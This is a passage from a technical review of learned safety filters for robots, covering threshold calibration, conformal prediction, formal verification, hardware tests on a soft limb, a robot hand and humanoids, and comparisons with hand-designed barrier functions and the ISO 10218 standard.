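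Training with delays cannot supply information that a sensor never captures, such as whether an opaque bottle is full. Engineers can add a sensor, make the filter more cautious, or give the network earlier readings, which may contain the missing information.

### Searching for a threshold

Raising the threshold can compensate for a critic that overestimates safety, as it can for discounting. A threshold of 0.3 would fully correct a uniform overestimate of 0.3, but real errors vary between states, so engineers have to search for a suitable value.

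Choudhary gives a procedure for finding a threshold:

1. Choose a random state x to which the critic gives a positive value V(x), and set a step size.
2. Run the fallback policy from x for one episode.
3. If the robot survives to the maximum episode length, move x a step in the direction that lowers V fastest. If it fails, move x in the direction that raises V fastest.
4. If the outcome differs from that of the previous run, halve the step size.
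5. Repeat from step 2 until V(x) hardly changes, and record its value.
6. Repeat the whole search from several random states and use the highest recorded value as the threshold.

Each search converges on a point where the fallback policy only just survives. If the critic overestimates the cart's value by 0.3 there, the search ends near 0.3. Using the highest result as the threshold guards against the largest error the searches found, but a few searches can easily miss a larger one. The procedure also has to place the robot in arbitrary states and let it fail, so it is practical only in simulation. The threshold therefore doesn't account for differences between the simulator and the robot. Choudhary treats this threshold as a starting point and recommends raising it by hand if necessary.

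It is unclear how the team found the threshold of 67.38 for its simulated car. The thesis attributes it to this search, but the paper by Sue and colleagues attributes it to "a generic hyper parameter sweep", which means trying many values and keeping the best. The difference affects how to interpret the filter's perfect safety rate, because the search uses only the fallback policy's runs, while a sweep could have selected the threshold based on its results on the same task the team reported.

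### Calibrating the threshold with measured errors

Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, set the threshold with conformal prediction, the ranking method that other filters use to calibrate their alerts. They tested it on a simulated car that overtakes one vehicle while avoiding another coming the other way. The critic learned from the discounted margin equation. Calibration then took four steps:

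1. The team ran the car 10,000 times with a filter at a threshold of zero and picked one random state from each run.
2. From each state, they ran the fallback policy in simulation and calculated the safety value it actually achieved.
3. They subtracted this value from the critic's prediction. If the critic had underestimated safety, they counted the error as zero.
4. They sorted the errors. To allow an error rate of 6%, the threshold is the 9,401st smallest.

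For a new state of the same kind, the critic then has at most a 6% chance of overestimating safety by more than the threshold. This guarantee applies to a single state and is averaged over possible calibration sets. A run has up to 200 steps, so the guarantee does not mean that 94% of runs will be safe.

The team trained five critics that differed only in their random starting weights. In 50 runs with each critic, the car failed in 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% and 22% of runs, compared with 46% without a filter. The critic with the 22% failure rate had the highest threshold. Tabbara and colleagues suggest that the high threshold made the fallback policy take over far from danger, in states that were rare in its training. If so, raising the threshold can sometimes make a robot less safe. However, a high threshold also means the critic had large errors, so its fallback policy may have been worse everywhere.

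A combined filter accepts the task action if at least one of the five critics still scores it as safe after calibration. Otherwise, it uses the fallback policy of the critic with the highest corrected score. This is the opposite of a pessimistic ensemble, because it again uses the highest of several noisy scores. With the combined filter, the car failed in 4% of runs, about half the average for the individual critics. Combining the critics therefore protected against an unlucky training run but did not beat the best single critic.

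Other methods calibrate a whole region of states. *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025) looks for an error bound δ such that, with a chosen confidence, at most a share ε of the states whose learned values are above δ are unsafe. *Reachability Barrier Networks* (2025) subtracts δ from every value. This has the same effect as raising the threshold from zero to δ, and it doesn't change the slopes, which some filters use to choose an action.

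Scenario optimization reaches similar bounds by a different argument. It chooses the least restrictive threshold that all but a permitted number of random test cases satisfy, then bounds the probability that a new case will violate it. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) proves that, with matching settings and the same data, the two methods produce identical estimates of the states a system can reach. They differ only in how to interpret the guarantee, so an engineer can choose whichever is more convenient.

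### How many test runs are enough

Calibration changes the threshold at which the fallback policy takes over, and this changes which states the robot visits. The calibration states may then no longer represent the states the robot visits. Tabbara and colleagues therefore also run the finished filter from new random starting states, as a second check, and count the runs with a failure.

If the true failure rate is p, the probability of n independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one for which this probability is 5%:

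(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

| Runs without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% |

If each run lasts 20 seconds, 1,000 runs without a failure are still consistent with about one failure every two hours of operation. Showing that the rate is below one failure per million runs would take one real robot almost two years of continuous testing. A simulator with 2,048 parallel copies running in real time could do it in about eight hours, but the bound would apply only to the simulated robot.

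Each failure seen in testing raises the upper bound on a filter's true failure rate. The combined filter of Tabbara and colleagues failed in two of 50 runs, so its true failure rate could be as high as about 12%. The best single critic failed once, and a difference of one failure is too small to show which is better.

The calculation also requires the team to finalize the filter before the test. If they try ten thresholds and report the one without failures, that threshold may have passed by luck, so they need new runs to test it. The runs must also be independent. A thousand runs on one floor in one afternoon provide little evidence about other floors.

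The most important gap is that the bound applies only to new runs drawn in the same way as the test runs. It does not cover changed conditions such as a heavier load, worn brakes or a new task policy that takes the robot to different states. An average can also hide a small region where the filter always fails. Suppose the filter wrongly approves every state in a high-speed corner of the cart's state space, but only 0.1% of test runs start there. The filter can pass a test for a 1% failure rate, yet a task policy that takes the cart into that corner will fail every time. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) makes the related point that a predicted region can contain a new sample with the promised probability and still be far from the full set of states the system can reach.

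The conditions behind a learning algorithm's guarantees may also not be met in practice. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that its experiments with humanoid and flying robots used fewer runs than its theory requires. Its guarantees also depend on estimation errors for which it has no tight bounds. The robots were safer in the experiments than the theory guarantees, but the proof does not establish that extra safety.

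### Proving a property for every state

Formal verification checks every state in a region instead of a sample. For a neural barrier function h, it must prove that wherever h is at or above zero, the robot is not in the failure set and some available action keeps h from falling too fast. A single exception disqualifies the function. The value functions Tan and colleagues learned for balancing a pole would fail, because the best variant satisfied the barrier conditions in only about three quarters of states.

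Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how one widely used program does this:

1. It writes the condition as a function F(x) that must be positive, and starts with a box containing all the states of interest.
2. It calculates a linear function that is guaranteed to lie below F throughout the box.
3. If the lowest value of the linear function is positive, the condition holds for every state in the box.
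4. Otherwise, it splits the box and repeats the calculation for each part, where the linear function can follow F more closely.

A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once. The result is a proof, a counterexample or, if time runs out, no answer. A counterexample is useful for further training because it shows where the function is wrong.

*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) used a similar method with triangular regions and their higher-dimensional equivalents. The largest network it verified had three hidden layers of 128, 256 and 128 units. Verification took 145 seconds, while an older solver ran out of time. On a network with two layers of 64 units, the new method took 1.7 seconds and the older solver took 635 seconds.

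The hardest case also had only two layers of 64 units, but took 36 minutes and three million regions to verify, so the difficulty depends on the system as well as the size of the network. The benchmarks were small standard problems, including a cart with a pole, which is usually described with four state variables. The simulated quadruped in Oh and colleagues' tests has 36 state variables. The work can grow exponentially with the number of variables, as in grid-based reachability analysis, although a verifier need not split along every variable. These results are still far from a proof for a whole walking robot.

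Verification also requires a model of the dynamics, f, which Q-learning was meant to avoid, because the proof depends on how each action changes h. If engineers fit f to data with a neural network, the verifier can include that network, but the proof then covers only the fitted model. Vertovec and colleagues' proofs also assume that the controller can adjust its action continuously, so they do not guarantee safety between the decisions of a robot that acts in steps. Kim and Kim's condition has the same limitation.

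## Tests on physical robots

Simulated trials and formal proofs depend on a model, so they cannot show how a filter performs when a coil is still hot, an object suddenly slips or a camera measures an angle incorrectly. Tests on physical robots can, but most are short because someone usually has to reposition the robot after each failure, which makes testing slow.

### Learning from real collisions

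Thananjeyan and colleagues ran an early hardware test of Recovery RL in 2020. Using camera images, a surgical robot arm had to reach a target without touching 3D-printed obstacles. The team had already trained the critic and the fallback policy on collisions it caused on purpose. Recovery RL's ratio of task successes to collisions was about three times that of the next best method tested.

The training data came from the real arm, so there was no sim-to-real gap, but every collision in the data had to happen on that arm. That is acceptable for a slow arm and plastic obstacles, but not for a humanoid that may break when it falls. Most later teams have trained in simulation and used the real robot mainly for testing.

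### A soft limb that bends when heated

Sue and colleagues tested their time-scaled reward on the silicone limb whose movement they could not describe with a formula. The limb has four shape-memory alloy coils, one on each side. An electric current heats a coil, which contracts above about 90 °C and bends the limb. A sensor in the centre measures the bend along two axes. The failure set contained every bend of 30° or more from the vertical.

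To build a simulator, Sue and colleagues recorded the limb making random movements and trained a model on the data. Their best model had a root-mean-square error of about 15°, half the permitted bend of 30°. When the simulated limb is at 20°, the real one could easily be at 35°, beyond the limit.

The team trained the filter in this simulator with DQN. The filter could choose among four actions, each of which moved the limb diagonally. None of them switched off all the coils, so the filter could counter a bend only by pulling the limb in another direction. The task policy was a 33-second script of the same four actions, meant to trace a diamond.

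With a threshold of 90, the recorded paths of the filtered limb stayed within 30°. The real limb needed such a high threshold because of errors in the simulator, and Sue and colleagues acknowledge that this made the filter very conservative.

The reward formula gives a rough idea of how conservative a threshold of 90 is. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the reward for a safe step is the remaining distance to the limit divided by 30°. With an exact critic, a limb that stays at 15° forever scores about 50, and one that stays at 3° scores about 90. The threshold would reject a steady bend of 15°, although that is only halfway to the limit. The limb could bend beyond 3° only if it soon returned close to the vertical, which is difficult when the coils cool slowly.

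Choudhary also measured how long the limb took to reach the limit at different thresholds, averaging five hardware trials for each. The limb took longer at higher thresholds, as the theory predicts. At the lower thresholds, the filter thus delayed failures but did not prevent all of them. Five trials are too few to show that a threshold is safe, because even if all five avoided failure, the true failure rate could be as high as 45%.

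The robot's critic did not receive the time, which the theorem requires, or the coil temperatures. When a limb is briefly still at 20°, its coil may be hot and about to bend it further, or cooling and about to let it relax. The critic has to give both cases the same score. A high threshold can compensate, but it also rejects actions in the harmless case.

The test shows that the filter can confine a real machine that is hard to model. The team did not report how much of the diamond the filtered limb completed or how often the filter replaced an action, so the test does not show how much of the task the limb can still do with the filter on.

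### A robot hand that must not drop objects

Chuang and colleagues ran a much longer test. Their robot hand has 16 motors and is mounted on an arm that sets its orientation. The hand had to move an object to a series of target positions and orientations without dropping it. The objects were a real lightbulb and plastic models of a duck, a knife and a wineglass.

The team trained all the networks in simulation and used them on the real hand without further training. One version received the object's position from a motion-capture system with eight cameras that track markers on the object. The other used only a depth camera on the wrist. The team tested each version with and without a filter, on all four objects and in six hand orientations. Each of these 96 runs had 50 goals lasting 10 seconds each, for a total of 4,800 goals and 13.3 hours.

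The filter was the team's version of ResSafe, which corrects every action instead of comparing a Q-value with a threshold. Chuang and colleagues compared it with Q-function filters only in simulation.

In the table below, the result before each arrow is without the filter, and the result after it is with the filter. Each result covers 300 goals. In the last column, a run without a drop counts as 500 seconds.

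| Input | Object | Drops | Goals reached | Goals reached at the stricter tolerance | Mean time to first drop (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion capture | Lightbulb | 2 → 0 | 297 → 292 | 277 → 268 | 427 → 500 |
| Motion capture | Duck | 7 → 2 | 291 → 262 | 255 → 194 | 298 → 441 |
| Motion capture | Knife | 4 → 1 | 288 → 281 | 234 → 216 | 257 → 470 |
| Motion capture | Wineglass | 3 → 1 | 266 → 263 | 141 → 128 | 352 → 449 |
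| Wrist camera | Lightbulb | 3 → 0 | 284 → 278 | 191 → 183 | 371 → 500 |
| Wrist camera | Duck | 12 → 2 | 264 → 233 | 152 → 95 | 268 → 392 |
| Wrist camera | Knife | 22 → 4 | 163 → 146 | 60 → 53 | 163 → 406 |
| Wrist camera | Wineglass | 51 → 40 | 151 → 143 | 56 → 50 | 111 → 117 |

With motion capture, the filter reduced drops from 16 to 4 in 1,200 goals. The share of goals reached fell from 95.2% to 91.5%. If the drops were independent, a reduction in drops this large would be unlikely to arise by chance, but the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 94%.

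With the wrist camera, the filter reduced drops from 88 to 46, and the share of goals reached fell from 71.8% to 66.7%. The wineglass accounted for 40 of the remaining 46 drops. For the other three objects together, drops fell from 37 to 6.

With motion capture, the hand reached an average of 42.9 goals before its first drop when it used the filter and 31.8 when it didn't. The filter is therefore most useful where a drop has serious consequences. If someone can simply put the object back, the unfiltered hand reaches slightly more goals overall.

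### Where the hand's filter helped least

The reduction from 51 to 40 drops for the wineglass is small enough to be due to chance. Chuang and colleagues attribute the poor result to differences between real and simulated camera images. To check this, they read out the camera-based task policy's estimates of position and orientation and compared them with the motion-capture data. For the wineglass, the estimated orientation was wrong by more than 45° in 21% of real steps, compared with 0.1% in simulation.

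Large orientation errors cannot be the whole explanation, because the knife had them at nearly the same rate, 22%, and the filter still reduced its drops from 22 to 4. The wineglass may also be harder to rescue once it starts to slip. Its position error was also larger on the real robot, with a median of 16.5 mm against 10 mm in simulation.

With motion capture and no filter, the real hand dropped objects in 0.7% to 2.3% of goals, depending on the object, compared with 3.7% to 9.1% in simulation. The simulated tests were probably harder because they used strongly varied physics and a wider range of hand orientations. The real hand thus benefited from training under difficult conditions, whereas the soft limb's filter had to compensate for a poor simulator.

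Many drops also came without visible warning. An object that seemed firmly held could slip after a barely noticeable change in a finger's movement. This is a problem for a filter that must recognize an action as dangerous before it intervenes. The learned correction adjusts every action a little, which the team suggests may be one reason it did better than the Q-function filters in simulation.

The team may have missed a few drops. They counted an object as dropped when it was more than 25 cm from the hand for 0.15 seconds. If the hand lost its connection, they discarded the attempt and repeated the goal. This could happen when an object hit the hand's USB cable, and some of those objects may already have been falling. The same rule applied with and without the filter, so it did not necessarily favour either.

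### The hand under unfamiliar conditions

Chuang and colleagues also moved the whole arm while the hand rotated an object, a condition not included in the networks' training. The hand kept hold of the object in 32 of 40 trials without the filter and in 38 of 40 with it. With so few trials, the difference could be due to chance. In three of the lightbulb trials counted as safe, the filtered hand kept hold of the bulb, but its fingers barely moved and the bulb stopped rotating.

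In another test, many of the goals were farther from the palm than in training. Depending on the object, the hand reached 28 to 42 of the 50 goals without the filter and 19 to 39 with it. Only the wineglass fell, twice with the filter and twice without it. The filter lowered performance here without measurably improving safety, perhaps because the task policy already handled these goals cautiously.

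The filter did not help with longer tasks either. The hand had to pick up and turn a wineglass, screw in a lightbulb, and place a duck upright. The hand succeeded in 18 of 25 attempts without the filter and 12 of 25 with it, even though the team had set the filter to intervene less than in the main test. The difference was largest for the duck, with 7 successes in 10 attempts without the filter and 3 in 10 with it. The training did not include picking up objects, so the filter may have treated necessary movements as mistakes.

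These results limit how far the main finding applies. The filter reduced drops in the kind of task the team had trained it for, but they found little or no benefit in two of the three other settings.

### Four-legged robots

Two projects from 2024 showed that learned safety networks can work on fast physical robots. *Agile But Safe* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) trained one policy to run quickly through cluttered spaces and another to prevent collisions. The four-legged robot switches between them based on a learned value, which estimates whether it can still reach its goal without a collision. The team trained all the networks in simulation and ran them on a real robot, indoors and outdoors, using its onboard sensors and computer.

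Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues tested gameplay filters, which simulate the fallback policy before accepting an action, on two different four-legged robots. People tugged at the robots, which also walked on terrain that was not in the simulator. These conditions are a harder test than a clear floor because they produce forces that the task policy does not account for. The filter did better than the alternatives without being retrained for the real robots.

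### Warnings on a humanoid

Chen and colleagues also measured how early the λ-Reachability networks detect danger, using their recordings of a real humanoid being pushed and having balls thrown at it. The networks served as a monitor and did not change any actions, so they could warn of a failure but not prevent it.

With λ = 0.99, the networks missed many dangerous states but still gave fairly early warnings. In a run lasting one second before a ball hits the robot, the first warning would come on average about 0.74 seconds before the hit, compared with about 0.14 seconds for networks trained with the discounted one-step equation. At 50 decisions a second, the robot would have about 37 decisions left before the hit instead of 7.

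In the balance test, the corresponding warning times were 0.81 and 0.62 seconds, a much smaller gap. A push affects the robot's movement at once, so even a network with a short horizon can soon detect the danger. A ball in the air does not affect the robot until it arrives, so the network has to predict the ball's path.

The hardware comparison is harder to interpret than the one in simulation because the two methods were trained differently. Chen and colleagues added several terms to the training of the λ-Reachability networks, including one that trains the network to classify states as safe or unsafe, but trained the discounted networks without them. In simulation, where neither method used these terms, λ-Reachability with a one-step horizon performed almost the same as the discounted equation. On the real robot, it gave a warning about 0.41 seconds before the ball hit, compared with 0.14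 seconds for the discounted networks. Part of the improvement on hardware therefore probably comes from the additional training terms, not from looking further ahead.

The published measures also give little information about false alarms. A network that always predicted failure would give the earliest possible warning and never miss a dangerous state. It would do badly on another of the team's measures, the error in the predicted margin, but that error does not show how often the monitor would interrupt a safe robot. Anyone building a filter on these networks would need to know this. The paper does not give the number of runs on real hardware.

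### Keeping a humanoid away from people and obstacles

*FAITH* also controlled a real Unitree G1, with boxes in place of a person. After a light push, the robot regained its balance without touching the boxes. After a hard push, it fell away from them, as in simulation, and landed on its legs and torso.

The demonstrations show that the network can run on a real humanoid and produce both responses, but not how reliably it does so, because the team reports no safety statistics for them. In simulation, the filtered robot stayed outside protected areas in all but about two of 4,096 walking runs (99.95%), a rate too high for a few demonstrations to confirm.

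The real robot also had less up-to-date information. Its laser scanner measured the surroundings 10 times a second, while the controller chose an action 50 times a second, so the controller used each scan for five decisions. A robot falling at 2 m/s moves 20 cm between scans. The team did not measure the effects of this delay, scan errors or communication delays.

A more recent project, *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion* (Li, 2026), used a simpler action space. It trained a filter for a Unitree G1 that had to walk past a bin with a radius of about 25 cm. The filter changes only the robot's forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate, and a separate controller turns these three commands into joint movements. This makes the filter much easier to learn than one that corrects every joint, but the separate controller has to prevent falls.

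Li compared filters that used a camera, a laser scanner or both, and found that using both gave the lowest collision rate. Li trained the networks first in simulation and then on recordings from the real robot. This method is a compromise between those used for the surgical arm, which learned from its own collisions, and the hand, which received no real training data. The recordings can correct some errors in the simulated images without the robot having to repeat all its training on hardware.

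The physical tests used ten fixed combinations of start, goal and obstacle positions. These combinations are useful for comparing sensors under the same conditions, but not for estimating a low collision rate. With one run per combination, even ten runs without a collision would be compatible with a true collision rate of up to 26%.

### How much the failure counts can prove

The table lists failure rates with a learned network in use, estimated from the published counts. The upper bounds are at 95% confidence and assume independent trials.

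| Test | Failure | Real trials | Failures | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft limb, Choudhary | Bend of 30° or more | 5 per threshold | Average times only | 45%, if all five trials at a threshold were safe |
| Hand with motion capture, Chuang and colleagues | Dropped object | 1,200 goals | 4 | 0.76% per goal |
| Hand with wrist camera, Chuang and colleagues | Dropped object | 1,200 goals | 46 | 4.9% per goal |
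| Humanoid with warnings only, Chen and colleagues | Loss of balance or hit by a ball | Not given | Not given | None |
| Humanoid near boxes, *FAITH* | Entering the protected area | Demonstrations only | Not given | None |

Only the hand experiment was long enough to give a useful estimate of a failure rate. With motion capture and the filter, the hand dropped an object about once every 50 minutes, compared with once every 12 or 13 minutes without the filter, but drops were still not rare. To show that the hand drops fewer than one object in 10,000 goals, the team would need about 30,000 goals without a drop, which would take 83 hours, while the test with motion capture and the filter lasted 3.3 hours.

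The longest test also provides little evidence about filters that use a Q-function to accept or reject actions, because the hand's filter does not work that way. The image-based filters on robot arms do use Q-functions at run time, but the tests with bags of sweets had only 15 to 60 trials per method. Even the filter that prevented every spill in 60 trials could have a true failure rate of up to 4.9%. These tests support the claim that Q-function filters can prevent some failures, but not that the remaining failures are rare.

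## Learned filters compared with hand-designed safety constraints

Most tests on real robots compared a robot with a learned filter to the same robot without one. Engineers can usually write a safety constraint by hand instead of training a filter. Hand-written constraints range from a cap on a single quantity to barrier functions based on a simplified model of the robot, and on some robots they work as well as a learned filter or better.

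### Caps on single quantities

The simplest hand-designed constraints limit one measured quantity, such as joint angle, speed, torque or temperature. A keep-out zone limits position, and a protective stop halts the robot when a reading crosses a limit.

A cap works best when the quantity responds at once to the robot's actions. Sabelhaus, Patterson and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Supervisory Control of Soft Robot Actuators*, used one to prevent overheating in a silicone limb that bends when shape-memory coils heat up, as in Sue and colleagues' soft limb. The temperature T of each coil approximately follows

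T(next) = a₁T + a₂u + a₃,

where u is the heating signal and the three coefficients come from calibration. At every step, a supervisor uses this formula to compute the largest permissible u. It then sends either this maximum or the pose controller's command, whichever is smaller.

At the maximum, the gap between the coil's temperature and its limit shrinks to (1 − γ)a₁ times its previous size. The constant γ, between 0 and 1, sets how fast the coil may approach the limit. If a₁ is close to 1 and γ is 0.2, a coil 10 °C below the limit may come within about 8 °C of it on the next step and about 6.4 °C on the one after. The rule is equivalent to a barrier condition with h equal to the remaining gap.

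In this model, a coil starts to cool as soon as the current stops, so every temperature below the limit is safe and there are no irrecoverable states to find. The formula also leaves out the limb's shape, so the supervisor doesn't need the model of bending that Sue and colleagues could not derive.

In one test, Sabelhaus and colleagues commanded the limb to bend by 40° with a temperature limit of 65 °C. Without the supervisor, the coil temperatures kept drifting upwards under two different pose controllers. The supervisor kept them at the limit, but this made the limb's pose less accurate. When a wall blocked the limb, the unsupervised coil heated so fast that the team switched it off by hand, while the supervised coil settled at the limit. The supervisor didn't need a model of the wall because the temperature formula does not depend on the pose.

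The proof covers every γ below 1, but the coils slightly exceeded the limit at higher values in that range because the formula is an approximation. The team found values below 0.3 safe in practice.

A cap that protects a component can also prevent the robot from completing its task. In *Learning to Balance Motor Thermal Safety and Quadrupedal Locomotion Performance*, Wan, Lin and colleagues (2026) walked a four-legged robot with a 3 kg load along a 650 m route. With an ordinary walking policy, one motor passed its temperature threshold after about five minutes and could then no longer supply enough torque. The robot covered less than half the route.

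### Barrier functions on simplified models

Position limits are harder to write because a moving robot cannot stop at once. Patterson, Xiao and colleagues (2023) worked with an arm made of two soft segments with rigid hexagonal plates in *Safe Control for Soft-Rigid Robots with Self-Contact using Control Barrier Functions*. If the arm bends too far, the plates touch, and the motors can break the arm if they keep pulling. The researchers modelled each segment as an arc of a circle and calculated how far each corner of its top plate was from contact. They subtracted 5 mm from each distance to get 12 barrier functions.

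The motors control forces, which affect the distance b only through its acceleration. The condition for each corner therefore includes the first and second rates of change of b, written ḃ and b̈:

b̈ + 2pḃ + p²b ≥ 0.

The constant p sets how early the filter slows the approach. At each step, a quadratic program finds the forces that satisfy all 12 conditions while staying as close as possible to the ordinary controller's forces.

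The team ran one trial on the real arm with the barriers and one without, both towards a pose that would have pressed the plates together. All 12 functions stayed above zero with the barriers, and some fell below zero without them. The motors' final output differed by roughly 50% between the trials. The trials show that the method can run on the real arm, but one of each kind is too few to estimate a failure rate.

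The example cart shows why p is hard to choose. The cart can brake at 2 m/s², so from 1 m away at 2 m/s it can only just stop before its limit. Suppose b is the distance to the limit. With p = 4, the condition allows the cart to coast at that point, but a tenth of a second later it requires braking at 3.2 m/s², more than the brakes can provide. With p = 2/3, it never requires more than 2 m/s² at speeds up to 3 m/s, but the cart must stay 3 m from the limit at 2 m/s, three times its stopping distance. The barrier based on stopping distance avoids both problems, but someone has to derive it.

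Patterson and colleagues left open whether barrier functions could also regulate a soft robot's contact with its surroundings. Dickson, Pacheco Garcia and colleagues (2025) did this on a soft pneumatic robot in *Safe Autonomous Environmental Contact for Soft Robots using Control Barrier Functions*. They predicted how far an object would give way under a permitted force, then used a barrier to keep the robot's tip within the corresponding positions. The force limit is only as accurate as that prediction, because an object that is stiffer than expected produces a larger force at the same tip position.

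### What the industrial robot standard asks for

Engineers who build industrial robots also have to consider ISO 10218, the international safety standard revised in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot and Part 2 its integration into a workplace. According to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*, Part 1 requires more than 20 safety functions, up from only a few in the 2011 edition. A safety function is a protective task the control system must perform reliably. Part 2 requires some functions, such as an emergency stop, and makes others optional or conditional. Mitsubishi Electric's example of an optional function is slowing down near an operator. ANSI, the American standards institute, describes another hand-designed safeguard in Part 1, a selector that can lock the robot in one operating mode, such as manual control at reduced speed.

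The standard also covers how reliably these functions must work. KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* explains the usual measure, the probability of a dangerous failure per hour. The previous edition required performance level d, which means fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, and a category 3 architecture, in which no single fault may disable the function. The new edition largely replaces this blanket rule with a level for each function, according to the machine-safety firm IBF Solutions. Both parts have been harmonised standards under the European Union's Machinery Directive since 7 September 2026.

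A neural network could probably meet the hardware part of these requirements. Two computers could run the same Q-network and stop the robot if their outputs differ, which would catch a failed processor. But if the network overrates a dangerous state, both computers will produce the same wrong score, and comparing them won't reveal the error. Engineers normally look for such design errors by checking software against a specification. They cannot review a network's weights line by line, so they would need a formal proof or a very large number of tests.

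To show by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that a robot has fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, it would have to run for three million hours, or about 340 years, without one. Formal verification has so far handled only much smaller systems than a walking robot. A Q-network on its own is therefore unlikely to qualify as a certified safety function today. It can still be part of the ordinary control system if the certified functions protect people even when the network is wrong.

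Part 1 of ISO's *Robotics* (2025) excludes medical robots, consumer products and service robots in places open to the public. It therefore may not cover the everyday use of many robots that researchers use to test learned filters. For example, it could cover a humanoid in a factory but exclude the same humanoid in a home.

### A humanoid near protected areas

*FAITH* compares the two approaches in the most detail. In simulation, a Unitree G1 humanoid had to follow velocity commands without any part of its body entering a protected area. A second task added a push to the robot at the start of each run.

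The hand-designed barrier treats the robot as a disc with a radius of 0.40 m that moves at exactly the commanded velocity. It changes only that command, which a finished walking policy then turns into joint movements. A constant called the gain limits how fast the robot may approach a protected area. A gain of 1 per second allows it to approach at up to 0.5 m/s from half a metre away, while a gain of 0 prevents it from moving any closer.

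The table gives the results over 4,096 runs per task. A run counts as safe if the robot never enters a protected area, even if it falls.

| Method | Walking: safe runs | Walking: return | After a push: safe runs | After a push: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 80.37% | 2428 | 21.53% | 123.2 |
| Written barrier, gain 0 | 99.95% | 2094 | 84.52% | 115.5 |
| Written barrier, gain 0.1 | 99.95% | 2182 | 83.35% | 116.3 |
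| Written barrier, gain 1 | 99.71% | 2362 | 78.56% | 117.1 |
| Written barrier, gain 5 | 94.80% | 2373 | 60.11% | 115.5 |
| Learned filter (*FAITH*) | 99.95% | 2365 | 85.45% | 80.0 |

When the robot only had to walk, the learned filter matched the hand-designed barrier's highest safety rate and earned 8% more return (2365 against 2182). With a gain of 1, the hand-designed barrier earned almost the same return as the learned filter, but the robot entered a protected area in about 12 runs instead of two. The value of the learned filter in this task therefore depends on how much harm the entries in those roughly ten extra runs would cause.

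After a push, the learned filter's lead over the safest hand-designed barrier was less than one percentage point, which could be due to chance. The learned filter's return was about 30% lower because it sometimes made the robot fall away from the protected area instead of keeping its balance. The hand-designed barrier can change only the velocity command, so it cannot make the robot fall deliberately. In the runs where every method failed, the average intrusion was about 15 cm with the learned filter and 17 cm with the hand-designed barriers.

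This is a strong result for a barrier that models the robot with only a few variables. The walking policy usually follows its commands well enough for the simple model to work, and the 0.40 m radius leaves some room for error. The barrier needed no training of its own, but the team tried four gains and none was best in both tasks.

The task policy used with the learned filter trained with that filter in place, but the policy used with the hand-designed barrier trained without the barrier, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the filter. The walking policy might have earned a higher return if it had trained with the hand-designed barrier in place.

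### Exact formulas, simplified formulas and learned ones

The double integrator allows a fairer comparison because the team trained task policies with each kind of filter. The barrier based on the exact safe set slightly outperformed *FAITH*, and every run was safe with either filter. Learning a filter brings no benefit when engineers know the correct formula.

A simplified barrier formula, which assumes the system can change its speed instantly, did worse than both. With a gain of 0.5, 99.95% of runs were safe, but the return was −241.39, compared with −220.64 for *FAITH*. With a gain of 3, no run was safe. At a distance of 0.5 from the limit, that gain permits a speed of 1.5, but the system can decelerate at only 1, so it needs a distance of 1.125 to stop. A low gain avoids this error by making the system approach every limit slowly.

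Oh and colleagues compared written and learned safe sets on their disturbed pendulum, which must stay within 60° of upright. One written barrier came from earlier work that had not limited the motor's force, so it was only a heuristic here. The team derived the other for the limited motor by assuming that it always pushes as hard as it can against the motion:

h = cos θ − 0.5 − 0.516ω²,

where θ is the angle from upright in radians and ω is the angular speed in radians per second.

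This barrier is valid but stricter than necessary. It permits a speed of at most 56° per second when the pendulum is upright. Under the same equations of motion, full motor force can stop the pendulum in time from about 170° per second, even against the worst disturbance. The barrier's limit is lower because its formula assumes only the braking that the motor can guarantee at 60°, where gravity pulls hardest. This is less than a tenth of the braking available near upright.

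The learned safe set nearly matched the exact one and was much larger than either hand-designed set. All three filters kept the pendulum up in every test run, but each filter's runs started near the edge of its own safe set, so the learned filter faced harder starting states. The result shows that a correct hand-designed barrier can still exclude many states from which the machine could stay safe. But the pendulum has only two state variables, so an engineer could use the grid solution directly, without a cautious formula or a neural network.

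### Missing comparisons on real robots

Direct comparisons on physical robots are rare. Choudhary's study of a soft limb that bends when heated includes no hand-designed filter, and it compares the learned filter with other reinforcement learning methods only in simulation. Even a crude rule, such as switching off every coil at a bend of 20°, would have been a useful baseline on the real limb. *FAITH* tests its written barrier only in simulation, and Chuang and colleagues tested their robot hand only with and without a learned filter.

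Some hardware tests include hand-designed barriers, but they compare these with versions that add a learned correction, not with a safety Q-function. Simulation results therefore remain the best evidence on which kind of filter protects a robot better, even though simulations leave out many of the model errors that matter on a real robot.

### Readable rules and wider coverage

The main argument for written constraints is that people can inspect and change them. An engineer can read a limit of 60 °C or a gap of 5 mm and trace a rejected action to the condition it violated. If the cart's track is shortened, the engineer can change the 2 in h = 2 − x − v²/4 to 1.5, for example. If the brakes lose half their strength, the engineer can change v²/4 to v²/2. A Q-network has no single number that corresponds to the brakes, so a new limit or a worn part usually requires more training and testing.

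Some learned filters can handle certain changes to a constraint without retraining because they take the constraint as an input. The humanoid in *FAITH* receives the distance to the nearest protected area in each of 64 directions, so the areas can move without a change to the network. This works only for arrangements similar to those in training. A different kind of constraint, such as not spilling a drink, would require a new network.

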